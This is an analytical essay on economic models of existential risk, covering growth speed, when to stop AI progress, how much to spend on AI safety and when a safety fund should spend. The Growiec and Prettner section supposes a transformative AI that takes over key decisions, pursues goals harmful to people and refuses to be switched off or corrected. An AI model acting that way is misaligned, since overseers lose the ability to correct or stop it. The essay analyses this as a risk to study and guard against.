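With ζ = 2, the safest speed equals the current speed times the square root of the ratio of state risk to transition risk, so two people who accept the whole model could still recommend opposite policies if they disagree about that ratio. Someone who thinks that four-fifths of today's hazard comes from existing technology and the rest from new research, a ratio of 4 to 1, would conclude that the safest speed is twice the current one. Someone who expects most danger to come from new AI systems might put the ratio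 at 1 to 4, which would make the safest speed half the current one.

### Giving up consumption for safety

None of this explains why the hazard rate should ever fall. The 2024 paper's explanation is that richer societies choose to lower it. Technology A sets the highest consumption society could have, and the planner keeps a fraction z of it (the paper writes x), so that C = A·z. The rest goes into safety, for example through bans on risky production or through pandemic detection. As *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a study of AI and human extinction, notes, this one fraction replaces the separate safety goods of Aschenbrenner's 2020 model. The hazard rate is

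δ = δ̄ · A^α · z^β, with β > α > 0 and β > 1.

The exponents α and β here differ from those in the two-sector model. A 1 percent increase in technology raises the hazard by α percent, and a 1 percent cut in z, the share of potential consumption that people keep, lowers it by β percent. In the paper's simulation, α is 1 and β is 2. If technology then doubles and people keep their old standard of living, z halves and the hazard is multiplied by 2 × ¼ = ½. If β > α, society can always become safer by putting all its new capacity into safety. Otherwise, it can avoid catastrophe only if consumption falls toward zero, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner count as destroying civilisation by other means. If β > 1, each further cut in consumption lowers the hazard by less than the last.

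The planner's rule follows from weighing 1 percent more consumption against the danger it adds. In units of well-being, the gain is proportional to C·u′(C) = C^(1−γ). The cost is proportional to β·δ·v, where v is the expected value of civilisation's future. Once the planner gives up any consumption at all, the two must be equal:

C^(1−γ) = β·δ·v, or δ = C^(1−γ)/(β·v).

While society is poor, consumption is worth more than the safety gained by giving it up, so the planner sets z to 1 and lets the hazard rise with technology. As A grows, the higher hazard, the more valuable future, and the falling value of extra consumption eventually lead the planner to start sacrificing consumption for safety. If γ is above 1, the hazard falls from then on, because C^(1−γ) keeps falling while v approaches a ceiling, as well-being does. With γ = 1.5 and v near its ceiling, quadrupling consumption halves the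 hazard. The result is another existential risk Kuznets curve.

The paper's first proposition gives the long-run outcomes if technology grows at a constant rate g.

| Risk aversion | Hazard rate in the long run | Lasting survival |
|---|---|---|
| γ > 1 | Falls exponentially, at the rate g·(β−α)(γ−1)/(β+γ−1) | Possible |
| γ = 1 | Falls in inverse proportion to elapsed time | Impossible |
| γ < 1 | Settles at a constant level above zero | Impossible |

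Consumption keeps growing in all three cases, so the planner never has to choose permanent poverty. But γ > 1 is enough for survival only if technology grows fast enough. With the simulation's values, technology that grew as a power of elapsed time would have to grow faster than the fifth power of time. If it grew by the same amount each year, for example, catastrophe would be certain.

When γ is below 1, acceleration can even shorten civilisation's life expectancy. A society that stagnates at a low level of technology may have a tiny hazard rate and last a very long time, whereas fast growth quickly raises the hazard rate to the constant level in the bottom row.

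In the simulation, technology grows 2 percent a year from 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible. The hazard rate reaches about 0.1 percent a year in 2024 and peaks at a little under 0.2 percent around 2049. In the long run it falls by 0.4 percent of its value each year, taking over 170 years to halve. From 2024, the probability of lasting survival is about 65 percent. More than nine-tenths of the cumulative hazard after 2024 comes after the peak, so the danger ends gradually.

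Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose the numbers partly to make the curve easy to see, and the dates on it are not forecasts. The 2019 draft also assumed a hazard of about 0.1 percent today, but its simulated probability of lasting survival was only 19.3 percent. That probability therefore depends mostly on the hazards it assumed for decades or centuries from now.

### What acceleration adds under a planner

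In the second proposition, which covers state risk when γ is above 1, any acceleration lowers cumulative hazard. It shortens the time spent at each level of technology, and sometimes it also lowers hazard through policy. People who expect faster growth have a more valuable future to protect, so they accept stricter safety measures at the same level of technology. Acceleration also brings forward the time when people are rich enough to want a low hazard.

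Trammell and Aschenbrenner work out what would happen if technology suddenly jumped ten years ahead in 2024. The hazard rate would immediately rise by 22 percent. But H would fall by 0.011, because society would avoid the hazard it would have accumulated in the skipped decade, and the probability of lasting survival would rise by about 0.7 percentage points. This is a modest gain from ten years of progress. In the same simulation, halving the hazard rate for about eighteen years from 2024 would raise the probability of survival by the same amount. The paper therefore supports safety measures that are well targeted and do little to slow general progress.

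Policy can also change what speed does to transition risk. The third proposition assumes γ > 1 and considers a brief acceleration. If the planner already gives up consumption for safety, acceleration lowers transition risk whenever

ζ < 1 + β/(γ−1).

With the simulation's β and γ, the threshold is 5. At ζ = 2, doubling the speed would cut the transition risk from a given step of technology by about a third, because the planner responds to the higher hazard rate with stricter safety measures. Without that policy response, doubling the speed would double the risk.

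The threshold is this generous partly because the model assumes that one sacrifice protects against every experiment under way. That is reasonable for the paper's example, monitoring wastewater to catch pandemics early, but not for safety equipment that every laboratory has to buy separately. The threshold also applies only once the planner has started spending on safety. Before then it is 1, as it is without policy, and in the simulation the planner spends nothing on safety until around 2049. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this complete inaction a potentially unappealing feature of a simple model, and a small change to the hazard equation would remove it. They cite an estimate that the world spent about $100 million specifically on existential safety in 2020, which probably leaves out much relevant spending. Today's world is therefore somewhere between the two cases, and we cannot tell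 from the model which threshold is closer to the truth.

The model is also of little use for deciding when to do research that takes years to pay off, because safety spending in the model lowers the hazard only in the year it is made and builds up no stock of safety knowledge. Waiting until the hazard is high makes sense for a service such as disease surveillance, which protects people only while it runs. The same planner would have reason to start earlier on research whose results lower every later hazard.

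### Thorstad's doubt about the time of perils

David Thorstad, a philosopher, questions whether the danger is temporary. The value of reducing risk now depends heavily on the answer. Suppose humanity faces a 10 percent chance of catastrophe every century, forever. It can then expect to survive 9 more centuries, and removing all the risk from the present century raises that to 10. If the risk is 1 percent a century, removing it from the present century raises the expectation from 99 centuries to 100. In both cases, protecting this century adds only one expected century. It would add vastly more only if later centuries were much safer.

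Thorstad complains that people mostly assert this time of perils without a strong defence. According to the forum *Summary* of his paper *High Risk, Low Reward*, he examined three arguments for it and found none convincing. One is that humanity's wisdom will catch up with its power, a claim he thinks nobody has made precise. Another is the Kuznets curve in Aschenbrenner's 2020 paper.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept the general complaint. They say in their slides that people have defended the claim surprisingly little, given its importance, and they offer their model as a defence. They respond to Thorstad's criticism of the earlier model in a footnote, where they say they believe the new model is robust to it but don't explain why.

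The 2024 model has some advantages over the earlier one. It lets technology raise the hazard directly, whereas in the earlier model the hazard came only from what people produced. It also considers dangerous discoveries separately.

But the eventual fall in the hazard still depends on assumptions that a sceptic can reject. Safety spending must be able to outpace the danger from new technology (β > α), including technology nobody has invented yet. Trammell and Aschenbrenner defend γ > 1 with evidence from macroeconomics, but they have no comparable evidence for β > α. They assume it because survival would otherwise be impossible at any tolerable level of consumption. That is a good reason to study the case where β > α, since speed makes no difference to survival otherwise, but it is not a reason to think that case likely. The model shows how a time of perils could end, but Thorstad asks for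 more than that.

### When one technology gets ahead of its safeguards

The results above apply when every technology that affects the hazard accelerates, dangerous and protective alike, and safety policy keeps up. The 2024 paper includes a counterexample in which policy does not keep up. In it, safeguards improve on a fixed timetable and divide the hazard rate by the square of elapsed time. If technology raises the hazard in proportion to the square root of elapsed time, H is finite and humanity may survive. If technology accelerates and raises the hazard in proportion to the 1.5th power of elapsed time instead, H is infinite and catastrophe is certain.

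Even without infinities, speeding up only some technologies can do harm. Suppose a method for engineering pathogens arrives in year 10, and a vaccine system that makes it harmless arrives in year 20. If the hazard rate in between is 0.5 percent a year, cumulative hazard is 0.05. If all technology moves twice as fast, the two arrive in years 5 and 10, and cumulative hazard halves to 0.025. If only the pathogen method speeds up, it arrives in year 5 but the vaccines still arrive in year 20, so cumulative hazard rises to 0.075.

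Trammell and Aschenbrenner draw the same distinction, saying that supporting vaccines while discouraging pathogen engineering may well reduce pandemic risk more than speeding up or slowing down all research. They also do not treat their result as a case against regulating dangerous technology, since much of the benefit of growth in their model is that it brings strict regulation sooner.

Whether faster AI development counts as a general acceleration depends on what limits safety research. If better AI speeds up safety research as much as capability research, the result for general accelerations may apply. If safety research takes a fixed number of years, because experiments have to run one after another or institutions take time to adapt, then faster AI resembles the pathogen method that arrives early. Trammell is now studying how far research has to wait for sequential experiments, and how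 the speed and order in which technologies arrive affect their catastrophic risks, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's page on his current work.

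## When to stop AI progress and how much to spend on safety (Jones)

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023; published in a journal as *The AI Dilemma* in 2024), Jones asked how long society should run an AI that speeds up growth but might kill everyone. He assumes that the danger ends when society stops using the AI. This makes stopping more attractive than in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, where a society that halts progress still faces danger from the technology it already has. In 2025, Jones asked how much people should pay to make AI safer if it is coming anyway.

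### The stopping rule

Suppose society runs the AI for T years. Consumption per person grows at rate g, from c₀ to c₀·e^(gT), and humanity survives with probability e^(−δT), where δ is the yearly hazard rate. Jones simplifies by letting all the growth and all the risk arrive at once, after which survivors consume the same amount forever. Expected well-being is then proportional to

e^(−δT) · u(c₀·e^(gT)).

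Running the AI a little longer adds well-being in proportion to g·c·u′(c) and loses it in proportion to δ·u(c). The planner continues while the gain is larger, and stops when

u(c)/(u′(c)·c) = g/δ.

The left side is the value-of-life ratio. Population and the discount rate drop out, because they scale the gain and the loss equally.

Jones sets g at 10 percent a year, five times the long-run American rate. He starts the ratio at 6, since a year of life in the United States is worth about $250,000 and a year's consumption is about $40,000. For δ he tries 1 percent and 2 percent, values he calls "completely made up". At 1 percent, the planner runs the AI until the ratio reaches 10. At 2 percent, the stopping point is 5, which is below the starting ratio of 6, so the planner never runs the AI. The table gives the results at 1 percent.

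| Risk aversion | Years of running the AI | Consumption, as a multiple of today's | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1 (logarithmic utility) | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| γ = 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| γ = 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

The answers differ so much because the ratio rises faster with consumption when γ is higher. For the ratio to rise from 6 to 10, consumption must grow 55-fold with logarithmic utility, but only by 57 percent with γ = 2, where the ratio is 7c − 1 and c is consumption relative to today's. Jones gives no figures for γ = 1.5, the value that Trammell and Aschenbrenner use, but his rule implies stopping after about eight years, with a total risk of 8 percent.

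People who agree about γ can still disagree about AI if their incomes differ. With γ = 2 and a yearly risk of 2 percent, someone with average American consumption would refuse to run the AI at all, while someone who consumes half as much would want to run it for about five years.

The rule also implies that safety research can lower humanity's chance of survival, because the planner runs a safer AI for longer to get more growth. Suppose that research has already halved the yearly risk, from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. With γ = 2, the planner runs the AI for 11 years instead of 4.5, and the total risk rises from 4.4 to 5.3 percent. With logarithmic utility, the planner runs it for 140 years, and the total risk rises to 50 percent.

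### When AI also lengthens lives

In Jones's second model, society chooses once between growing at 2 percent a year without AI and adopting an AI that permanently raises growth but may kill everyone on the day it arrives. Jones adds up the well-being of everyone alive at each date, so the death rate matters as well as consumption. Let d be the discount rate plus the death rate minus the birth rate. Jones's central value for d is 2 percent, which includes a death rate of 1 percent a year.

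With γ = 2, total well-being is proportional to

7/d − 1/(d + g).

The first term is what people would enjoy with unlimited consumption, and the second is what they miss out on because their consumption is limited. The largest acceptable risk is the one that makes gambling on AI exactly as good as going without it.

| | d | Total well-being | Largest acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, 2% growth | 2% | 350 − 25 = 325 | |
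| AI brings 10% growth | 2% | 350 − 8.3 = 341.7 | 4.9% |
| AI brings infinite consumption at once | 2% | 350 | 7.1% |
| AI brings 10% growth and halves the death rate | 1.5% | 466.7 − 8.7 = 458 | 29% |

With γ = 3, even infinite wealth adds little, because people are already fairly close to the most well-being that consumption can give them. They would accept only a 2.6 percent risk in return for infinite consumption. If γ is 1 or less, well-being has no ceiling and they would accept any risk short of certain death, which Jones finds unappealing.

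A lower death rate changes the result because it raises the first term, which accounts for nearly all the value. Jones explains that extinction and ordinary death are measured in the same units, years of life lost, whereas extra consumption has diminishing returns. In the table's example, halving the death rate would justify an extinction risk of about 26 percent even if AI did not raise growth.

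Caring more about the future can make the planner more or less cautious, depending on whether AI also lengthens lives. If d is 0.55 percent and AI brings only infinite consumption, the acceptable risk falls to 3.1 percent, because extinction destroys a more valuable future. But if AI also halves the death rate, d falls to 0.05 percent and the acceptable risk rises to 91 percent. Part of this rise comes from population growth, since Jones holds the birth rate fixed while people live longer. But he shows that the acceptable risk can still be high without continuing population growth. If the number of births each year is fixed and nobody discounts the future, doubling everyone's lifespan doubles the population, and a planner who adds up well-being would accept a 50 percent risk.

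These results treat a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of the population. Jones notes that many people would disagree and would set lower limits on acceptable risk. The results also assume that only the AI that might kill everyone can provide the longer lives. If narrower medical AI could provide them without that risk, longer lives would be no reason to take it.

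### How much a delay has to achieve

*The A.I. Dilemma* leaves out safety research. Jones says in the conclusion that it may be best to delay AI until nobody can lower the risk any further, and that calculations like his apply only after that.

Jones's numbers for γ = 2 give a rough estimate of when a year's delay is worthwhile. Suppose the risk is 4 percent if society adopts the AI now. If the AI only raises growth to 10 percent, waiting a year is worthwhile as long as research during that year brings the risk below about 3.9 percent. If the AI also halves the death rate, research has to bring the risk below about 3.4 percent, because the AI would have saved some of the people who die during the delay. The model has no equation for how fast research lowers the risk, so we can't use it to judge whether either target is realistic.

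Tom Houlden added the option to pause to Jones's model in a forum post, *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*. In August 2025 he reported that his code had mistakenly stopped at a local optimum instead of the best one overall. The corrected code finds that some pause is optimal in certain cases.

### The spending model

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, takes the arrival of AI as given. The planner has income y, spends x of it on reducing the risk and consumes the rest. At the end of a period of T years, everyone dies with probability δ(x), which falls as x rises. If V is the present value of the life that people would otherwise go on to have, the planner chooses x to maximise

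u(y − x) + (1 − δ(x))·V.

At the best x, the last dollar is worth as much in safety as in consumption:

u′(c) = −δ′(x)·V.

If s is the share of income that goes to safety, this first-order condition becomes

s/(1−s) = η · δ · V/(u′(c)·c),

where η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. For a first estimate, Jones takes η as 0.01 and the risk as 1 percent. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, roughly 180 times a year's consumption per person. Multiplying the three gives 1.8 percent of gross domestic product (GDP).

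To go further, he needs a curve for how spending lowers risk, and he assumes

δ(x) = (1−φ)·δ₀ + φ·δ₀·e^(−αx).

Here δ₀ is the risk without any spending, φ is the share of that risk that spending can remove, and α sets how quickly the removable risk falls as spending rises. In the baseline, δ₀ is 1 percent, φ is one half, T is ten years, and γ is 2. Spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk, lowering the total risk from 1 percent to 0.75 percent. The planner values only the welfare of people now alive.

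| Change from the baseline | Optimal spending, share of GDP each year | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Initial risk 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Initial risk 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Money can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% | 0.57% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% | 0.78% |
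| The danger arrives after 20 years | 10.2% | 0.62% |
| Future people count as much as one present population | 29.5% | 0.56% |

Jones then ran 10 million simulations, drawing each uncertain parameter at random from a range, such as 0 to 2 percent for the initial risk. Optimal spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent of GDP in 65 percent of the runs and zero in 33 percent, where the risk was small or money did little to reduce it. When he let the initial risk go as high as 10 percent, average spending rose to 20.7 percent of GDP and the share of runs with no spending fell to 13 percent. These shares depend on the ranges Jones chose, so they are not the odds that spending on AI safety is worthwhile.

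### The comparison with Covid-19

Jones compares these figures with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans faced a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent and gave up about 4 percent of GDP in response. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least that high. In a survey of AI researchers that Jones cites, the median estimate of existential risk was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question.

The comparison shows that rich societies will accept large losses to avoid deaths, but not that 4 percent was the right amount. Jones grants this, and in earlier work he and two co-authors estimated that Americans would have been willing to give up 28 percent of a year's GDP to avoid Covid-19 deaths altogether. He also grants that the pandemic was short, whereas AI safety might need money for a decade or more. A more important difference for safety research is that people could reduce infections by staying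 at home, but nobody knows of an equally direct way to convert money into safer AI.

### A problem with the units

The shares of GDP in the table are hard to reconcile with the value of life used to calculate them. At $10 million a life, lowering the risk from 1 percent to 0.75 percent is worth $25,000 per person. In the baseline, that reduction costs a year's GDP, or about $85,000 per person. Yet the planner spends 15.8 percent of GDP each year for ten years, which adds up to more than one and a half years' GDP.

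The cause appears to be a mismatch of units. In the March 2025 draft, Jones measures the value of life in years of consumption but spending in ten-year blocks of GDP, and sets both units equal to 1. This makes spending look ten times as worthwhile as it is. Jones does the same in his August 2025 slides, where he treats people's willingness to pay 60 percent of one year's GDP to eliminate the removable risk as a willingness to pay 60 percent of GDP every year.

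If both are measured in years, the baseline planner spends nothing. Spending 15.8 percent is then optimal at an initial risk of 10 percent instead of 1 percent, and spending 8.3 percent at a risk of 5 percent instead of 0.5 percent. So the case for very large spending still holds for someone who accepts the survey medians, but not for someone who puts the risk at 1 percent and shares Jones's other assumptions. More of the simulation runs would also end with no spending.

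The first estimate also shrinks, from 1.8 percent of GDP every year to 0.18 percent a year over ten years, which is still about $56 billion a year for the United States. It stays above zero because a constant η makes the first dollars extremely effective, whereas on Jones's curve they do little more than later ones. So the effect of the first few billion dollars determines whether the optimum at a 1 percent risk is tens of billions of dollars or nothing.

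### Nobody has measured what the money buys

The main objection to the spending model is that Jones assumes how effective spending is without evidence. He says much the same himself, and in his slides he calls the argument from the value of life incomplete until one asks how effective mitigation is. In his January 2025 draft, he called spending 1.8 percent of GDP "likely optimal". By March he had changed this to "could be optimal" and added that willingness to pay must be multiplied by effectiveness. Jones says he can't give the right number but is confident that it is far above current spending, as Gilson (2026) reports in an article for Stanford's business school.

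The assumed curve also implies that society can buy safety on any scale at short notice. At 1 percent of GDP, the United States would spend more than $310 billion a year. According to figures cited in *The Economics of p(doom)*, about 400 people worldwide worked on AI alignment in 2022. The field has grown since then, but training enough people to use that much money well would take years, and Jones's curve doesn't account for this delay.

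The timing of the spending also doesn't matter in the model. A dollar spent in the first year of the period lowers the final risk exactly as much as a dollar spent in the last. The danger comes all at once at the end, so safety knowledge protects nobody before then, and later researchers do not build on earlier results. The planner therefore has no reason to front-load safety research, and a longer warning period only spreads the spending over more years.

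### Catastrophe at takeover or later (Growiec and Prettner)

Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner, who wrote *The Economics of p(doom)*, take up Jones's one-time gamble and add catastrophes that come later. They consider transformative AI, which can do every economically valuable task better than people. Let p₁ be the probability that it arrives, p₂ that it then takes over the most important decisions, and p₃ that its goals conflict with human flourishing from the start. Even if its goals are good at first, they may later turn out to be wrong, and with probability p₄ nobody can correct them. The probability of doom is then

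p₁·p₂·p₃ + p₁·p₂·(1−p₃)·p₄.

If, for illustration, each of the four is one half, the probability of doom is 19 percent. Growiec and Prettner do not try to estimate the real values. They describe several ways a late catastrophe could happen. The AI might pursue too narrow a version of human welfare and stop providing something people need, such as fresh water. Rapid growth might have side effects that the AI fails to correct. Or the AI might stop working after people have lost the ability to run the economy without it.

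They then ask how much risk a planner would accept for faster growth. Consumption grows 1.75 percent a year without a takeover, because slow human decisions hold the economy back, and between 5 and 40 percent a year with one. The table shows their results for 30 percent growth and a discount rate of 3 percent.

| | γ = 1 | γ = 1.5 | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest acceptable chance of extinction at takeover | 45% | 0.28% | 0.001% |
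| If extinction is certain, earliest acceptable date after takeover | 42 years | 196 years | 379 years |

They prefer the middle column. With its values, if there is also a 0.003 percent risk of extinction at takeover, the planner accepts at most a 1.2 percent chance of extinction fifty years later. If the hazard rate keeps rising with the logarithm of consumption, the planner never accepts the AI.

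These limits are far stricter than Jones's, mainly because of an assumption about how good life already is. Growiec and Prettner set well-being to zero at a minimum level of consumption, and their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that minimum. With γ = 1.5, a year of life is then worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with 6 in Jones's work. Substituting Jones's ratio and changing nothing else raises the acceptable risk at takeover from 0.28 percent to about 16 percent. So the finding that a planner would reject almost any risk depends on a value of life far above the usual estimates.

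Growiec and Prettner also calculate what the planner would pay to remove the risk entirely. Even with logarithmic utility, the planner would give up 87.5 percent of consumption every year, forever, to avoid a 10 percent chance of extinction at takeover. They conclude that the world spends far too little on AI safety. But the 87.5 percent figure assumes that the risk can be eliminated with certainty, which nobody can currently do. To turn it into a sensible research budget, one would need to know how much risk a given amount of research removes, which is also the missing number in Jones's model.

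Growiec and Prettner list other limits of their analysis. They compare growth rates chosen in advance, so they cannot calculate the best rate of growth, and they do not let growth vary after the takeover. They also use one number, γ, both for how people spread consumption over time and for how much extinction risk humanity should accept, and they warn that the two may be largely unrelated.

They argue that researchers must solve the safety problem before a takeover, because an AI in control would not let anyone switch it off or change its goals. That would make the takeover the deadline for safety research, but their model doesn't include the research process, so it doesn't show how early the work has to begin or whether delaying the AI would give researchers enough time to finish it.

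## Spending a safety fund when the arrival date is unknown (Cook and Corlouer)

Jones's planner decides how much of national income should go to safety. A charitable fund for AI safety has already committed its money to that purpose and only has to decide when to spend it. Unspent money earns interest, so waiting lets the fund pay for more research in total. But research takes time to build up, and advanced AI may arrive before the fund has spent most of its money.

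In early models, such funders mostly did best by being patient. Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, cite Trammell's work on a philanthropist with a low discount rate who faces a constant interest rate and diminishing returns. Others extended it to existential risk that changes over time and to funders who allocate labour as well as money. Estimates of the right spending rate were a little over 1 percent of capital a year. Cook and Corlouer thought this too low because the estimates left out how soon artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI that matches people at most mental work) might arrive and how hard it would be to make safe.

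### Money, research and influence

In their model, one funder controls all the money set aside for AI risk. The fund M changes by

dM/dt = r·M − x_R − x_I,

where r is the growth rate of unspent money, and x_R and x_I are yearly spending on research and influence. The stock of research, R, includes safety knowledge, skilled researchers and safe AI models. Influence, I, is control over how developers build AGI, whether through personal contacts or through legislation. With Cook's central guesses for the parameters, the stocks change by

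dR/dt = x_R^0.3 − 0.03·R and dI/dt = c·x_I^0.2·I^0.3 − 0.25·I.

Research spending has an exponent of 0.3, so doubling a year's budget produces only 23 percent more research. Two years at a steady budget therefore produce 62 percent more than one year at double the budget. Diminishing returns also weaken the case for saving, because money that grows 20 percent in a year buys less than 6 percent more research.

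In the model, research loses 3 percent of its value each year, so half is gone after 23 years. Cook chose this rate by asking how much research on the language models of 2022 would still be useful if AGI came in 2050. His guess of 1 to 30 percent implies a yearly loss of 12 to 3 percent, and he used 3 percent. The loss depends only on time, unlike transfer loss in Gan's later model, which comes from advances in AI. Influence halves in under three years. It also becomes more expensive as other groups compete for it. The factor c, which measures influence per dollar, falls from 1 in 2015 to 0.6 in 2022 and eventually to 0.02.

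### From preparedness to safe AI

Research and influence combine into preparedness, Z:

Z = (0.6·R^0.3 + 0.4·I^0.3)^(1/0.3).

If the two stocks are equal, Z equals either of them. With no influence at all, Z would be only 18 percent of R, because safety knowledge does little good if developers ignore it. The probability that AGI turns out safe is an S-shaped function of preparedness,

q = 1/(1 + e^(−k(Z−Z₀))),

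where k sets how steep the curve is and Z₀ is the preparedness that gives even odds. Extra preparedness achieves little at the bottom of the curve, a lot in the middle and little again at the top. Cook and Corlouer consider an easy, a medium and a hard problem, in which AGI arriving in 2022 would have been safe with probability 25, 10 and 4 percent. They also make the curve flatter for harder problems. Reaching even odds therefore takes about 5.5 more units of preparedness in the easy case, 22 in the medium case and 64 in the hard case.

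The funder maximises

∫ p(t)·q(t)·e^(−dt) dt,

where p(t) is the probability density for AGI arriving at time t. The discount rate d, 2 percent a year, mainly covers the chance that some other catastrophe makes the work useless first. For p(t), Cook and Corlouer use a log-normal distribution, which starts at zero, peaks early and has a long tail of late dates. They fit it to two dates, such as a 50 percent chance of AGI by 2040 and 75 percent by 2060.

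### How fast to spend

They then solve numerically for the best spending path. The table shows average spending on that path from 2022 to 2030 and how much the path improves the funder's objective compared with spending 4 percent of capital every year, half on research and half on influence. For the hard problem with later arrival dates, they give slightly different spending rates in different places.

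| Difficulty | Median arrival | Best yearly spending, share of capital | Improvement over the 4% rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 2030 | 25% | 37.6% |
| Easy | 2040 | 18% | 18.4% |
| Easy | 2050 | 15% | 11.8% |
| Medium | 2030 | 30% | 39.3% |
| Medium | 2040 | 12% | 14.9% |
| Medium | 2050 | 10% | 12.0% |
| Hard | 2030 | 35% | 12.3% |
| Hard | 2040 | 6–8% | 5.9% |
| Hard | 2050 | 5–9% | 1.6% |

Cook and Corlouer estimated that funders were then spending at most 3 percent a year, below the best rate in every row. In the medium case with a 2030 median, a funder who followed the 4 percent rule would lose 28 percent of the achievable chance of success. The more common rule of spending only what the fund earns does better because the fund was growing quickly, but it still loses 5 to 13 percent of the achievable chance.

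For comparison, halving the fund lowers the chance of success from about 32 to 22 percent in their baseline, and a fund ten times as large raises it to 67 percent. Bad timing can therefore reduce the chance of success nearly as much as losing half the money, but in most of the cases it reduces it far less.

The highest spending rates also depend on the funder being confident about the inputs. Cook later drew nearly all the inputs at random from wide ranges and looked for the schedule that did best on average. The best constant rate was 4 to 6 percent a year. If the rate could change once, the best schedule was about 8 percent until 2030 and 6 percent afterwards. He used few samples, but these rates are above what funders were spending and far below 35 percent.

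### What changes the answer

A higher discount rate means spending sooner. When Cook and Corlouer assumed that the fund would grow 5 percent a year, instead of at a rate that starts at 20 percent, the best spending rate fell, even though saving had become less rewarding. This is probably because slower growth makes the funder poorer over time, and poorer funders save more in this model. A small fund has to save before it can spend enough to reach the steep part of the success curve, while a rich fund can spend that much immediately.

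Cook and Corlouer did not test research depreciation separately. By itself, it makes early research less useful if AGI arrives late. If research depreciates at 3 percent a year, 58 percent of the work done in 2022 is still useful in 2040, compared with only 12 percent if it depreciates at 12 percent a year. Fast depreciation therefore seems to favour waiting, but it can also favour spending now. If influence fades quickly or soon becomes very expensive, and research cannot replace it, the funder can do little about late arrival dates and does better to concentrate on early ones.

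Cook and Corlouer think the model's biggest weakness is how it treats safety research that the funder doesn't pay for, such as academic work. If there is a lot of such research, the funder's spending schedule hardly matters. The model also assumes that spending can't delay AGI and that better AI doesn't speed up safety research. It has about 40 adjustable inputs, and Cook says he spent at least five minutes thinking about each of his estimates, "sometimes no more".

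One commenter in the forum discussion thought the model's general approach was sound but its errors were large enough to make the numbers unreliable. For instance, the value of last-minute spending seemed to depend on whether one counted money in dollars or in millions of dollars. Cook replied that the main results assume no last-minute spending. The commenter also noted that a funder who controls only part of the money has to consider how other funders will respond, which makes this a game theory problem. Another commenter suspected either that spending much faster could do harm, perhaps by giving the funders a reputation for waste, or that good projects had run out.

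### Spending most after the likeliest date

In Cook and Corlouer's second model, the funder instead chooses when to convert capacity into direct work, such as adding safety features to current AI systems. Capacity includes skills, people and trust as well as money, and its growth slows from 40 to 20 percent a year. Direct work loses about 39 percent of its value each year, so the funder does most of it around the time AGI is expected. Spending is heaviest after the most likely arrival date, which one commenter found so counter-intuitive that they asked whether it refuted the model.

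A log-normal distribution of AGI arrival dates peaks long before its median. With a 50 percent chance of AGI by 2040 and 75 percent by 2060, the peak is around 2027, but the chance that AGI arrives before then is only about 13 percent. A funder who spent everything by 2027 would have nothing left in the other 87 percent of cases.

Cook and Corlouer explain that waiting is better as long as capacity grows faster than the discounted probability of arrival falls. For the 2040 distribution, the probability density never falls by more than about 6 percent a year. Adding the 2 percent discount rate gives at most about 8 percent, far below the 20 percent growth in capacity. So the late peak depends on assuming that the safety community can keep growing 20 percent a year for decades. If growth levelled off sooner, there would be less reason to wait.

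### A simpler model with money left over

In a simpler model on the same forum, shorter timelines also call for faster spending, but the rates are much lower. Once a decade, the funder chooses how much to spend on research. If total research reaches some unknown amount before AGI arrives, the AGI is safe. Otherwise, everyone dies. With a median arrival date of 2050, spending peaks at about 3 percent of capital a year. If the median is a century away, the funder spends nothing for fifty years and then about 1 percent a year. If it is ten years away, the funder spends 5 percent a year in the first decade and 1 to 2 percent after that if AGI still hasn't arrived.

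The simpler model's rates are lower largely because the funder can put leftover money to good use after safe AGI arrives. In an earlier draft, leftover money had no value, and the funder spent a much larger share each decade, sometimes all of it. Cook and Corlouer also give leftover money no value, so their high rates suit a fund that can spend only on AI risk. A donor with other good causes should spend more slowly.

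The simpler model also has a labour version. If recruiting and training earn a 20 percent yearly return and the community starts with 1 percent of the labour it needs, everyone builds capacity until the median date of 2050 and only then begins research. This resembles Cook and Corlouer's second model and depends just as heavily on long-lasting growth.

### Which work to do early

The philosopher Toby Ord made a similar distinction, without equations, in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014). He argued that one reason to wait is that people are nearsighted about the future, so research on a distant danger may address the wrong problem. Another is that someone else may later do the research more easily with better tools. But finding out early that a field is heading in the wrong direction prevents more wasted effort, and training is useful for longer if it comes at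 the start. An hour spent building a movement early might also produce a hundred extra hours of work later. Finally, research may need an early start if each step depends on the one before (serial depth), though Ord was least sure how much this mattered.

He concluded that the next decade should go mainly to setting direction, building skills and growing the field, with most research on specific risks coming later. He thought it plausible that such research was worth less than a tenth as much in 2014 as it would be later. He made exceptions for research that attracts other researchers or shows whether a risk is real.

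This advice assumed that AGI was decades away. Ord cited a survey in which the median expert expected roughly human-level AI by 2040, and the median leading AI researcher expected it by 2050. His decade of preparation ended in 2024, so on his schedule specific research should now get more of the effort.

### Arrival dates in 2022 and late 2026

Cook and Corlouer's inputs date from 2022. They used the median AGI forecast on the prediction site Metaculus, which was then 2040. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) reports a Metaculus median of 2041 and notes that the forecaster Ajeya Cotra had recently moved her own median from 2050 to 2040. Cook and Corlouer estimated that $4 billion was committed to AI risk, based on fortunes of about $32 billion in the effective altruism movement. More than half of that wealth belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose company FTX collapsed within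 weeks. A smaller fund would by itself have lowered the best spending rate.

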